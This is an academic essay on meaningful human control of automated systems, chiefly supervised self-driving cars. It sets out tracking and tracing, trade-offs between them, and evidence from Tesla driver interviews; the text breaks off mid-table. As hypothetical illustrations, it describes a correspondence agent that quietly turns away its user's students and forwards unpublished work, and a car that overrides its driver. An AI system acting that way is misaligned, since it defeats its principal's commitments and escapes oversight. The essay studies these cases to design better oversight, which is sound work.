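# When tracking and tracing conflict: trade-offs in designing for meaningful human control

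## What do the tracking and tracing conditions ask of a designer?

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act without a person directing each step, such as self-driving cars or weapons that pick their own targets. A machine meets it when people keep enough control to prevent harm, and when someone can fairly be held responsible for any harm that still happens. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the non-governmental organisation Article 36. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. Governments adopted the phrase before they agreed on its meaning, and Liu and Xu still find no universally accepted definition.

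*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, is the starting point for much of the later work on cars and other civilian machines. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions. Tracking requires, roughly, that the system respond to the right human reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to a person who understands it and knows they may have to answer for it. They wrote both as design requirements because they thought ethical aims do the most good while a technology is still being designed.

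### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Matthias (2004) had already described the problem behind the account in *The responsibility gap*, starting from the idea that we can blame people only for what they could predict and control. Once a machine learns from experience, the people around it may no longer be able to predict its behaviour, and then blaming them is unfair. Society can either refuse to use such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.

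Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that keeping a human "in the loop", with some part in the machine's operation, is not enough for meaningful human control. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options to influence anything that matters. Even a person with real causal power can fall short if they cannot react well under the circumstances or misunderstand what the machine can do. In 2016 a driver died after his car, in autonomous mode, classified a large white truck ahead as a piece of sky. He was in the loop, since he was sitting at the controls and could have prevented the crash by braking in time.

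Some kinds of legal liability require only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal courts usually look for knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that names a soldier or a driver as the responsible party without making sure that these four elements are present may bring a charge that is both unfair and hard to prove. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technologies for managing crises, similarly treats responsibility as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures, from design to review after use.

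### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took a stronger notion of control from the philosophy of free will: guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if every action has causes that trace back to things outside them. This view suits machines because a compatibilist can ask whether the process that led to an outcome was of the right kind, even when a machine took the decision. A philosopher who rests responsibility on a special human power to act free of prior causes may have to conclude that responsibility disappears as soon as a machine takes a decision.

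Fischer and Ravizza call that process the mechanism and set two tests for it. First, it must be "moderately reasons-responsive", meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person recognises strong reasons for or against an act and can bring themselves to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see that they ought to go out into the street and help a stranger but find it almost impossible, so their mechanism fails this test. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, and people make it their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may react morally to them because of those effects, and having good evidence for both views. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly relied on a random mechanism and cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons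 quite flexibly but fails the second test, because the reasons are someone else's.

Fischer and Ravizza had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the account to machines by borrowing the view, held by some philosophers of mind, that thinking extends into a person's tools and surroundings. On their account, if a commander attacks using an autonomous weapon, then the weapon, its interface and its crew are all part of the mechanism through which the commander acts. The two tests then apply to this whole system, with reasons-responsiveness becoming tracking and ownership becoming tracing.

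### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that you know something only if your belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose you watch what you think is this year's Wimbledon final, see Federer about to win, and switch off. Rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play then resumes and he wins this year's final too. Your belief that he is champion is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same had he lost, so you did not know it.

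The same test applies to a machine. A commander might rely on a system to establish whether children are near a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were present and would not report them when they were absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the system to track the reasons of the people who use it. If those reasons were different in a way that mattered morally, the system's behaviour would have to be different too. They state formally that a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between the person and the final effect.

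The clearest illustration is a classifier that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorts new photographs without a mistake. Most of the wolf pictures in its training set had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the classifier had learned to track the snow instead of the animal. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. For a designer, this is mostly a point about testing. A classifier can score perfectly on pictures that resemble its training set and still fail completely at tracking, and to find the failure somebody has to vary the background while keeping the animal the same. Probabilistic systems can still satisfy the tracking condition, given some threshold for how much reliability is enough.

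The definition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. They may be those of the operator, designers, legislators or the public. A car that will not break the speed limit for an impatient driver can therefore be under meaningful human control, because it tracks the reasons of the people who made the law. Such control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the advantage it brings. On their account both conditions hold, since the weapon responds to her bad reasons and she is clearly culpable. A theory of control ought to give that answer, because we would not want to say that she had lost control of the attack.

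Reasons also differ in their distance from the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close in time to the action and narrow in content, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are further off and broader, like plans, values, and the norms of a role or an institution. A car can respond to every proximal reason its driver has, slowing and merging on demand, and still fail to respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The 2016 crash fits this description. The car took over the steering as the driver intended, but its behaviour did not respond to his broader intention to arrive alive.

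The distinction also applies beyond vehicles. Baum and colleagues imagine a software agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Sending a particular draft is a proximal matter, while keeping unpublished work confidential is a distal one. The agent could send a thousand drafts exactly as she wished and still breach confidentiality once.

### Tracing

Moral philosophers use "tracing" to mean finding the source of responsibility for an act in an earlier choice. A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been incapable of driving any better at that moment, but we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Tracing can also clear people. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace responsibility to that person instead.

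Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's earlier choices to a chain of many people and machines. Their condition is that among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system there is at least one human being who meets two sub-conditions:

- (a) they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
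- (b) they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

Tracing requires only one person somewhere along the chain, but that person must meet both (a) and (b). Tracing can therefore fail even when someone has the necessary knowledge. In one example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one meets both (a) and (b), so there is a responsibility gap.

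The words "in a position to" make the tracing condition weaker than it may look. A driver with an unread manual in the glove compartment is arguably in a position to understand the car. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask more of commanders. However strict the legal duty, they say, the system may be out of control if the commanders do not in fact perceive its actions as their own. This stricter reading seems better for design, because a person who could have understood the system but did not will not prevent harm. They insist that the point of tracing is to have people in the chain who are able and motivated to do so, not only to find someone to blame afterwards.

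Tracing puts duties on designers as well as operators. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that pilots defer to by default in split-second emergencies but can override. In van den Hoven's view, a pilot must check beforehand whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. If the pilot could have checked and did not, responsibility traces back to that omission. Pilots can only check so much and rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for the rest, so designers must at least not make checking impossible or unreasonably hard.

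### From a value to a requirement

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a tool that engineers can use to turn these conditions into something they can build. The tool, called the value hierarchy, has three levels. The top level is a value, such as privacy or safety. The middle level consists of norms, which spell out what respecting the value means in a particular context. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which are specific enough to guide the design and to check the design against them. Each level can have sublevels. A designer can work down from the value, or start from an existing requirement and ask what it is for, which reveals hidden norms and values.

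*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018), a write-up of a lecture by Van de Poel, gives a numerical example about housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

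A ruler can show whether a cage gives each hen 450 square centimetres, but not whether that is enough space or whether space is the right way to think about a hen's welfare. Van de Poel therefore separates conceptualisation, which fixes what a value means in general, from specification, which turns it into norms and requirements for a context. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control over one's own data, the app needs a screen on which users choose what to share and with whom. The lecture's audience also objected that someone who cares about hens might decline to design a cage at all, and Van de Poel conceded that his method does not cover that question.

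### A car under its driver's supervision

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0, where the driver does the driving, to level 5, where the system drives everywhere. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible for the driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) places most systems now on sale at this level. At level 3, a person must still take over when the system requests it.

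The level 2 car is a good case for a hierarchy because the driver stays legally responsible while doing less and less of the work. Meaningful human control is the value at the top, with tracking and tracing directly beneath it. These two conditions are still much more abstract than the design of a steering wheel. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) offers an intermediate step, four properties that a system should have.

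1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain, and the machine stays within it. An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and allowed to work, such as certain roads in certain weather. The moral version adds what the system ought to do to what it can do, as a hammer can injure someone but ought to be for nails. For a car it would include reasons such as avoiding crashes, saving time and giving older people more independence.
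2. People and machines have appropriate and compatible representations of the system, of each other and of the situation. If the driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software is set to leave control to the driver, nobody is driving.
3. The relevant people and machines have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that the people can act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that alerts its driver at the very last second leaves the driver with full authority and no use for it.
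4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The links run forwards, so that whoever takes a morally weighty decision knows it at the time, and backwards, so that investigators can readily find the decisions behind an outcome.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the fourth property may demand more than the original tracing condition, which did not require anyone to be able to inspect the link. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

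In the tracking branch of the hierarchy, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules, and sometimes unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's private reading of them. Other road users also have reasons, and cyclists have the strongest because they are hurt most in a collision. The driver's reason is of a different kind, since people want such a car largely to be relieved of the work of driving. In the tracing branch, the person in question is the driver. Sub-condition (a) splits in two, because understanding the car means both knowing what it is doing and being able to act on that knowledge. Sub-condition (b) becomes the norm that drivers know they are answerable. The requirements and tests in the table are illustrations, and a real project would have to set figures for them from trials.

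| Condition | Norm | Example of a design requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The car obeys traffic law | It keeps to posted limits, signals and right of way throughout its operating domain | Test drives past every type of sign and signal in the domain |
| Tracking | The car protects cyclists | It leaves a fixed minimum distance when passing, or stays behind | Track tests with dummy cyclists in varied light, clothing and backgrounds |
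| Tracking | The car leaves the driver little to do | It holds lane and distance without routine help from the driver | Count of driver inputs and alerts per hour |
| Tracing | The driver knows the current mode | One constant signal shows who is steering | Pause a simulated drive at random and ask the driver |
| Tracing | The driver can take over in time | Alerts come early enough for ordinary drivers, and the wheel yields to them | Measured takeover times, including failures without any alert |
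| Tracing | The driver knows they are answerable | Training before first use covers the driver's duties and the car's limits | Ask drivers afterwards who would answer for a crash |

Two features of the table come from the theory. The cyclist test varies the background because of the husky example, and not every requirement has to apply to the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy tracking if planners gave it a separate lane, and that tracing may call for new kinds of driver training and licensing.

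Reading the hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what each requirement is for, helps designers catch requirements that are easy to measure but beside the point. For example, a rule that the driver must keep a hand on the wheel is presumably there so that the driver can take over in time. But a hand on the wheel is only a proxy for attention, and a driver can keep one there while watching a film.

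George and colleagues have turned part of the scheme into statements that drivers rate from 1 to 10 after each drive in a simulator. "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" represents the third property, and a statement about feeling responsible for the driving task represents the fourth. Three more cover the second property, including whether the car seemed to understand the driver's intentions. None covers the operating domain. The ratings measure what drivers feel, which is closely related to sub-condition (b) but less so to (a). Drivers who overestimate the car may rate their control highly, so a designer who wants evidence for (a) has to test separately what drivers know about the car's limits.

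## How can two conditions that are both required pull against each other?

Two requirements for the level 2 car are hard to satisfy together. Under tracking, the car should leave the driver little to do. Under tracing, the driver should be able to take over in time, even when the car fails without an alert. A car that holds its lane for an hour without help meets the first requirement well, but it also gives the driver an hour in which paying attention seems unnecessary.

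This clash is not inevitable, because the definitions allow tracking and tracing to both hold in full. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers "can and should" combine higher autonomy with human control, although they are cautious about weapons. Critics such as Peter Asaro hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda suggested that a weapon may stay under sufficient control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack, provided that the commanders who deployed it followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control an attack without acting close to it in time or space, but they doubt that present procedures are enough, since commanders may not understand what they are deploying.

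So the conflict must lie lower in the value hierarchy, among requirements and the designs that engineers can build. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* makes a similar point about values in general. On this view, only the practices around values conflict, so people can sometimes remove a conflict by redesigning the practice and its technology. That is a reason to look for a better design, but one may not exist, and an engineer who has to choose now must choose among the designs available.

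### One choice, two effects

The two conditions can conflict because a single design choice often affects both. The most obvious such choice is how much the system does alone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful human control. After the driver in the 2016 crash failed to react to repeated warnings, a car with more automation could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, which would have served his plan to arrive alive. But a car that handles more situations also gives its driver fewer chances to learn how it behaves.

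Designers must also decide whether the driver or the car has final authority. A driver who can always override the car is clearly in charge, but can also override it by mistake or for a bad reason. They must also choose how much the system adapts. A car that keeps learning its driver's habits may respond to more of the driver's reasons, but what the driver learned about the car in training gradually becomes outdated.

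The same difficulty arises outside vehicles, in Baum and colleagues' example of a research leader whose software agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each message, she knows exactly what goes out in her name, but she is back to doing the work she delegated. If she reviews only the overall pattern, the agent can work freely, but she may discover too late that it spent a week turning away most of the students who wanted supervision. Each refusal had a good reason at the time, because students tend to ask at short notice. Looser checking here weakens tracking as well as tracing, since the agent failed to respond to her commitment to mentoring.

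### Levels of tracking and tracing

We can ask how much tracking a design gives up for tracing, or the reverse, only if both conditions come in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the responsiveness required varies with context, although the 2018 definition reads like a pair of pass-or-fail tests. A care robot, for example, should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop should. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a design meets to a greater or lesser extent. We can roughly think of the tracking level as the share of relevant situations in which the system's behaviour would change as it should if the reasons or the facts changed, with more serious situations counting for more.

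The understanding that tracing requires comes in degrees, although tracing looks more like a yes-or-no matter because it requires at least one person who meets sub-conditions (a) and (b). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The general must compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of weapons that people operate, and judge whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place. The general must also consider how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff can switch the weapon off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general might understand four of these well and the rest only vaguely.

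The same person must meet both (a) and (b), so adding up everybody's understanding would be misleading. It is better to take the lower of each person's two marks, and then the highest result anywhere in the chain:

tracing level = the maximum, over all persons *p*, of min(*a*ₚ, *b*ₚ)

Here *a*ₚ is how well person *p* understands the system, and *b*ₚ is how well they understand that they are answerable. Suppose a weapon's programmers score 90 on *a* and 20 on *b*, while its commanders score 30 on *a* and 90 on *b*. The tracing level is only 30, although each kind of understanding reaches 90 somewhere in the chain.

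### Tension, conflict and dominated designs

The available designs are those a manufacturer could actually build, given the technology, money and law of the time. Each design *d* has a tracking level *k(d)* and a tracing level *c(d)*. Design *d* dominates design *e* if *k(d)* ≥ *k(e)* and *c(d)* ≥ *c(e)*, with at least one inequality strict. A design is **dominated** if another available design dominates it. Someone who cares only about tracking and tracing never has a reason to choose a dominated design.

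Tracking and tracing are in **tension** when, among the undominated designs, doing better on one condition means doing worse on the other. This happens whenever two undominated designs have different scores. If *d* does better than *e* on tracking, it must do worse on tracing, because otherwise it would dominate *e*. Tension is absent only when some design is at least as good as all the others on both conditions.

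Tracking and tracing **conflict** when no buildable design reaches the minimum level, or floor, for both. Tension often exists without conflict, since several designs may reach both floors while some offer more tracking and others more tracing. Conflict can also exist without tension. If one design is the best on both conditions and still falls below a floor, the technology is not good enough yet, and there is no trade-off to make. The harder case is when some designs reach the tracking floor and others reach the tracing floor, but none reaches both. This case always involves tension, because a design that was best on both conditions would have reached both floors.

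The five designs in the table and their scores out of 100 are invented. George and colleagues found that the literature lacks methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and automated cars supports meaningful human control, so there are no established measurements to use.

| Design (invented) | What the car and driver do | Tracking | Tracing | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
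| A. Warnings only | The driver drives, and the car warns of hazards | 80 | 95 | No |
| B. Hands-on automation | The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver keeps hands on the wheel | 88 | 80 | No |
| C. Hands-off automation | The car does the same, and the driver only watches the road | 94 | 55 | No |
| D. Unsupervised automation | The car drives, and nobody on board supervises it | 97 | 20 | No |
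| E. Hands-off, poor display | As C, but the driver cannot easily see what the car is doing | 90 | 50 | Yes, by C |

Tracking rises from A to D because each car makes up for more of the driver's lapses. If the driver of car A misses a cyclist and then ignores the warning, nothing in the system responds to the cyclist's reasons. The example assumes that tracing falls, but whether automation has this effect on real drivers is an empirical question. The tracing scores also assume that the manufacturer has used its terms and conditions to put all responsibility on the driver, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe as one way for tracing to fail. The engineers and drivers of a highly automated car may then be like the weapon's programmers and commanders, with nobody scoring well on both *a* and *b*. Design D's tracing score could be much higher if the manufacturer accepted responsibility for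 it.

The poor display in design E lowers both scores, because the driver understands less of what the car is doing and may leave it set to a speed or route they do not want. C scores higher than E on both tracking and tracing, so we can reject E without deciding how much tracing matters. If we compared E only with B, it might seem to make up for its weak tracing, because it scores higher on tracking, by 90 to 88.

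The other four designs are in tension because each step from A to D gains tracking and loses tracing. This would remain true under any change of scale that kept the order of the scores. We would need weights for the two conditions to say whether a step is worth taking. Whether there is also a conflict depends on the floors. With a tracing floor of 75, design B would pass if the tracking floor were 85, but no design would pass if it were 90.

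### When the disagreement is about whose reasons count

The impatient driver and the legislators who set the speed limit both have reasons that bear on the car's speed, and the car cannot satisfy both. This is a conflict inside tracking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show how a designer might settle such cases with two rules:

1. The system ignores any proximal reason that clashes with a more distal one, and may respond to all the others.
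2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, it responds to the most proximal.

In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's stories, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives home herself through thick fog. The car lets her, until it cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wreck she has not seen. Her intention to keep driving straight conflicted with her more distal plan to get home safely. In the other story, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot, does not feel like stopping, and pushes the accelerator. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to get out and help, because a legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on giving distal reasons priority. A designer who cared more about drivers' freedom could put some proximal reasons first, and they think reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car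 should track. More people have competing reasons where human drivers and automated vehicles share the road. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) treats that setting as a problem of its own.

These cases differ from a conflict between tracking and tracing. If everyone agreed on which reasons count and in what order, the dispute about speed would end, but the tension among designs A to D would remain. Drivers, cyclists and legislators could all want the car to avoid the cyclist, and the driver would still understand some designs better than others.

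One event can involve both problems. Once we accept that the duty to rescue comes first, John's car tracks the right reasons. But John has no control over where it stops. If it stopped in a dangerous place and another driver ran into it, it would be hard to hold John responsible, and we would have to find someone else who met (a) and (b).

### Is accountability just one more reason to track?

Someone might object that the conflict lies entirely within tracking. People want somebody to be answerable for what machines do, and laws often require it. That is a human reason, and a fairly distal one, so a system that leaves nobody answerable fails to track it. On this view, the tracing condition adds nothing new, and we should settle a clash between accountability and safety the same way as one between a driver's hurry and the speed limit.

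Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They write that a system without the right link to a person is not under meaningful human control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be, and they compare it to a brainwashed person. The objector could reply that they drew the line in the wrong place. But a system can respond to the demand for accountability without anyone being fit to answer for what it does. Suppose a car will not start until the driver ticks a box accepting responsibility. The car works this way only because legislators want drivers to be accountable, so it tracks their reason. Yet the driver can tick the box without knowing anything about the car's limits. Tracking depends on how the system behaves, so the car can satisfy it without anyone having the knowledge that tracing requires.

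Veluwenkamp (2022) gives a deeper reason to keep the two apart. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations on which a person acts, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an act whether or not anybody notices them. If Alida wrongly believes that it is going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take an umbrella to work but no normative reason. Earlier work on meaningful human control often described the reasons that a system should track as intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must instead be about normative reasons if the theory is to rest on the same idea as the theories of individual responsibility that give it much of its appeal. On those theories, a drug addict lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop, even though she acts on motivating reasons all the time.

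It can be hard to say whose reasons a system is tracking. Some normative reasons are agent-relative, like a reason to visit someone because she is your mother. Others are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to anybody in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, since the fact that an act would produce more happiness counts in its favour for everyone. Suppose they are right, and a car responds perfectly to the reasons for avoiding a cyclist. The driver, the designer and the legislator all have those reasons, so knowing that the car tracks them is not enough to identify who is in control. Defining a weapon as under control whenever it chooses the option with the fewest casualties would not help either. If it then killed someone unjustly, we could not tell from the definition who was responsible.

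Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would contradict many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that entirely to tracing, the option he finds most plausible. If he is right, absorbing tracing into tracking would remove the only part of the account that identifies a particular person as responsible.

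Baum and colleagues think this gives up too much. In their view, the reasons a system should track often come with a role. Even if the case for confidentiality rests on reasons everybody shares, the research leader is bound by her institution's norm because she belongs to the institution, and she has a duty to her students because she supervises them. An agent that tracks these reasons is tracking hers, so tracking can identify her as the responsible person. They accept that this works only where somebody has such a role.

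This seems right, but the objection still fails. A role can settle who ought to answer for the agent without giving that person any understanding of it. The research leader might not know that her agent forwards unpublished manuscripts to any correspondent with a plausible reason to ask. She would then fail sub-condition (a), even if her role clearly made her answerable.

The objector is still right that people have reasons to want someone answerable. But if we counted those reasons in a design's tracking score and also scored tracing separately, we would count accountability twice, so we leave them out of the tracking scores for designs A to E.

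### If both conditions are necessary, what is there to trade?

A different objection is that two necessary conditions cannot be traded off against each other. If tracking and tracing are both necessary for meaningful human control, then a design that fails one is not under such control, however well it does on the other. Similarly, a better ticket does not make up for a missing passport when you board an international flight. On this view, talk of a trade-off is a mistake, or a way of excusing designs that fail.

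The objection is correct about designs below a floor. If a tracing level of 20 is too low, design D is not under meaningful human control, even with 97 for tracking. But tracking and tracing come in useful degrees, unlike tickets and passports. They are more like the strength and height of a bridge, which must carry a certain load and let ships of a certain size pass underneath. An engineer must meet both minimums, but above them may accept a little less spare height for a little more strength. Similarly, if A and B both clear the floors, a designer can reasonably ask whether 8 more points of tracking are worth 15 fewer points of tracing. More of either is still valuable above the floor, since a car that responds to more situations prevents more harm, and a driver who understands the car better is more likely to step in when it fails.

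Tracking and tracing can be traded against each other only above the minimum required for each. This limit works only if people set the minimums for good reasons and keep to them. Suppose a regulator finds that no hands-off car meets the minimum for tracing, and lowers it until one does. The regulator has then accepted less tracing in return for more tracking, below the level that was supposed to be necessary.

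## How does added autonomy weaken tracing?

If a driver stops following what the car is doing, tracing can still hold as long as someone else, such as an engineer at the manufacturer, meets both (a) and (b). Added autonomy therefore threatens tracing most when it affects everyone in the chain. It can do this by giving operators less to do, so that they gradually lose touch with the system, and by making the system harder for the people who design and deploy it to understand, because it responds to more reasons in more places.

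### How an operator loses touch

Suppose a driver changes from car A, which only warns her of hazards, to car C, which steers and controls its speed while she watches the road. In car A she corrected the steering every few seconds and learned from these corrections how the car behaved on a wet bend or in a side wind. In car C she can only watch, so she has fewer ways to learn what the car can and cannot do. This weakens sub-condition (a).

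Watching is also difficult. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. As the driver's vigilance falls, she loses operator awareness, meaning her current grasp of what the car is doing, what it may do next and whether she must act. She may know that the car copes badly with roadworks and still not notice roadworks ahead.

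The car's reliability adds to the problem. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours and she drives 300 hours a year. She sees about three mistakes a year, enough to keep her wary and show her what to watch for. If engineers then make the car a hundred times more reliable, she will see one mistake in about 33 years. She will have good reason to trust the car but almost no experience of how it fails, which also weakens sub-condition (a).

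A driver who trusts the car has little reason to watch the road, so her attention goes to a passenger, the scenery or a phone. She also gets out of practice. Bainbridge found it ironic that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest parts, and the operator has to do them without the daily practice that used to make them manageable. Bainbridge suggested that the systems that need human intervention least often may need the most operator training.

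When the driver has to take over, she must look up, work out what is happening, decide what to do and then do it, perhaps with rusty skills. She may not have enough time. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people keep track of complex situations, wrote in 2017 that as designers add automation and make it more reliable, operators become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over when they must. She called this the automation conundrum. A slow takeover does not change the driver's general knowledge of the car, but that knowledge will not prevent harm if she cannot act on it in time.

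The loss of involvement can also weaken sub-condition (b). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend more on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. A driver who did nothing for an hour before a crash may struggle to see the crash as her own doing, even if she accepts that a court would blame her.

The more reliable car can still be the better one. Suppose that over 10,000 hours the old car makes 100 mistakes and the driver catches 90 per cent of them, so she misses 10. The new car makes one mistake on average over the same period, but she catches only 20 per cent of its mistakes, so she misses 0.8 on average. The new car is more than ten times safer. The system as a whole responds better to everyone's reasons for avoiding a crash, but the driver is in a worse position to answer for the crashes that remain.

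### Is an inattentive driver like a drunk one?

Someone might object that inattention does not weaken tracing. Just as we trace a drunk driver's crash to his decision to drink, we could trace an inattentive driver's crash to her decision to switch on the automation when she knew she had to keep watching.

This is a good answer for some drivers. Somebody who watches a film at the wheel makes a choice much like the drinker's. But vigilance also falls in people who are trying hard to pay attention. They did not choose to drift off and could not have prevented it by resolving to concentrate. Their only earlier choice was to use the car as the manufacturer intended. We could blame them for that only if they should have foreseen that they would be unable to follow the manual's instructions, and the manufacturer was much better placed to foresee this.

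Other people may blame the driver anyway. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people held drivers disproportionately accountable for collisions, even when the car's limits left the drivers little chance to respond. Such blame could make drivers more aware that others will hold them to account, which is part of (b). But (b) is about legitimate reactions, and it would be unfair to blame a driver for failing to do what hardly anyone could have done.

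### Where the loss becomes steep

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on people working with automation, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the general pattern that Bainbridge and Endsley had described. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes over later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

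As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved. Workload also fell, although this pattern was weaker. But people knew less about the situation, and they performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. The paper concludes that better routine performance and lower workload trade off directly against awareness and manual skill.

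For cars, this boundary lies roughly between a system that warns the driver about a cyclist and one that decides how to steer around the cyclist. In the invented example, that is the step from design A to design B, where the tracing score falls by only 15 points, compared with 25 from B to C and 35 from C to D. The meta-analysis suggests that 15 may be too small. But the driver of car B still has her hands on the wheel, which may keep her more involved than the operators in many of the experiments. The meta-analysis covered awareness and performance but not whether people knew they were answerable, so it supports the assumption that tracing falls from A to D but is not enough to determine the scores.

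### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana and colleagues provide more recent evidence from interviews with people who use automation every day. For an earlier project, researchers had recruited 103 Tesla users through online groups, mostly in North America, and interviewed them over Zoom for an average of 78 minutes. Suryana and colleagues analysed 99 of the interviews, leaving out four in German. The interviews never mentioned meaningful human control, so the analysts had to work out afterwards which answers bore on tracking and which on tracing.

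The drivers talked about two systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from other cars, and drivers used it mainly on highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta was a test version that also made turns and changed lanes on ordinary streets. Both were level 2 systems, so the driver had to supervise them. Tesla chose FSD Beta testers partly by their safety scores and warned them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

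To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues examined drivers' descriptions of four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane keeping. For each description, they checked whether the feature had worked as Tesla says it should and whether the driver trusted it and felt safe. Blind spot monitoring and lane keeping met both criteria in more than 80 per cent of cases. Emergency braking and collision warnings did less well. Some drivers credited them with preventing crashes they had not seen coming. Others described failures to react to debris on the road, or "phantom braking", when the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Paula and colleagues in which 78 per cent of drivers were unable to override phantom braking.

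Tracking also failed in bad conditions. Drivers described bright sunlight blinding a camera, and Suryana and colleagues name rain, snow and faded lane markings as other causes. In some cases a feature did what Tesla intended but not what the driver wanted. One car stayed in its lane but passed so close to parked vehicles that the driver felt unsafe.

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues focused on the driver, because under Tesla's terms the driver is responsible. They turned Tesla's instructions into criteria and counted how many drivers gave each kind of answer. The counts do not add up to 99 because one driver could give several kinds of answer, and the study kept only those given by at least five drivers.

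| Tesla's instruction | Kind of answer | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your hands on the wheel | Keeps both hands on it | 39 |
| | Keeps one hand on it | 13 |
| | Depends on which system is on | 16 |
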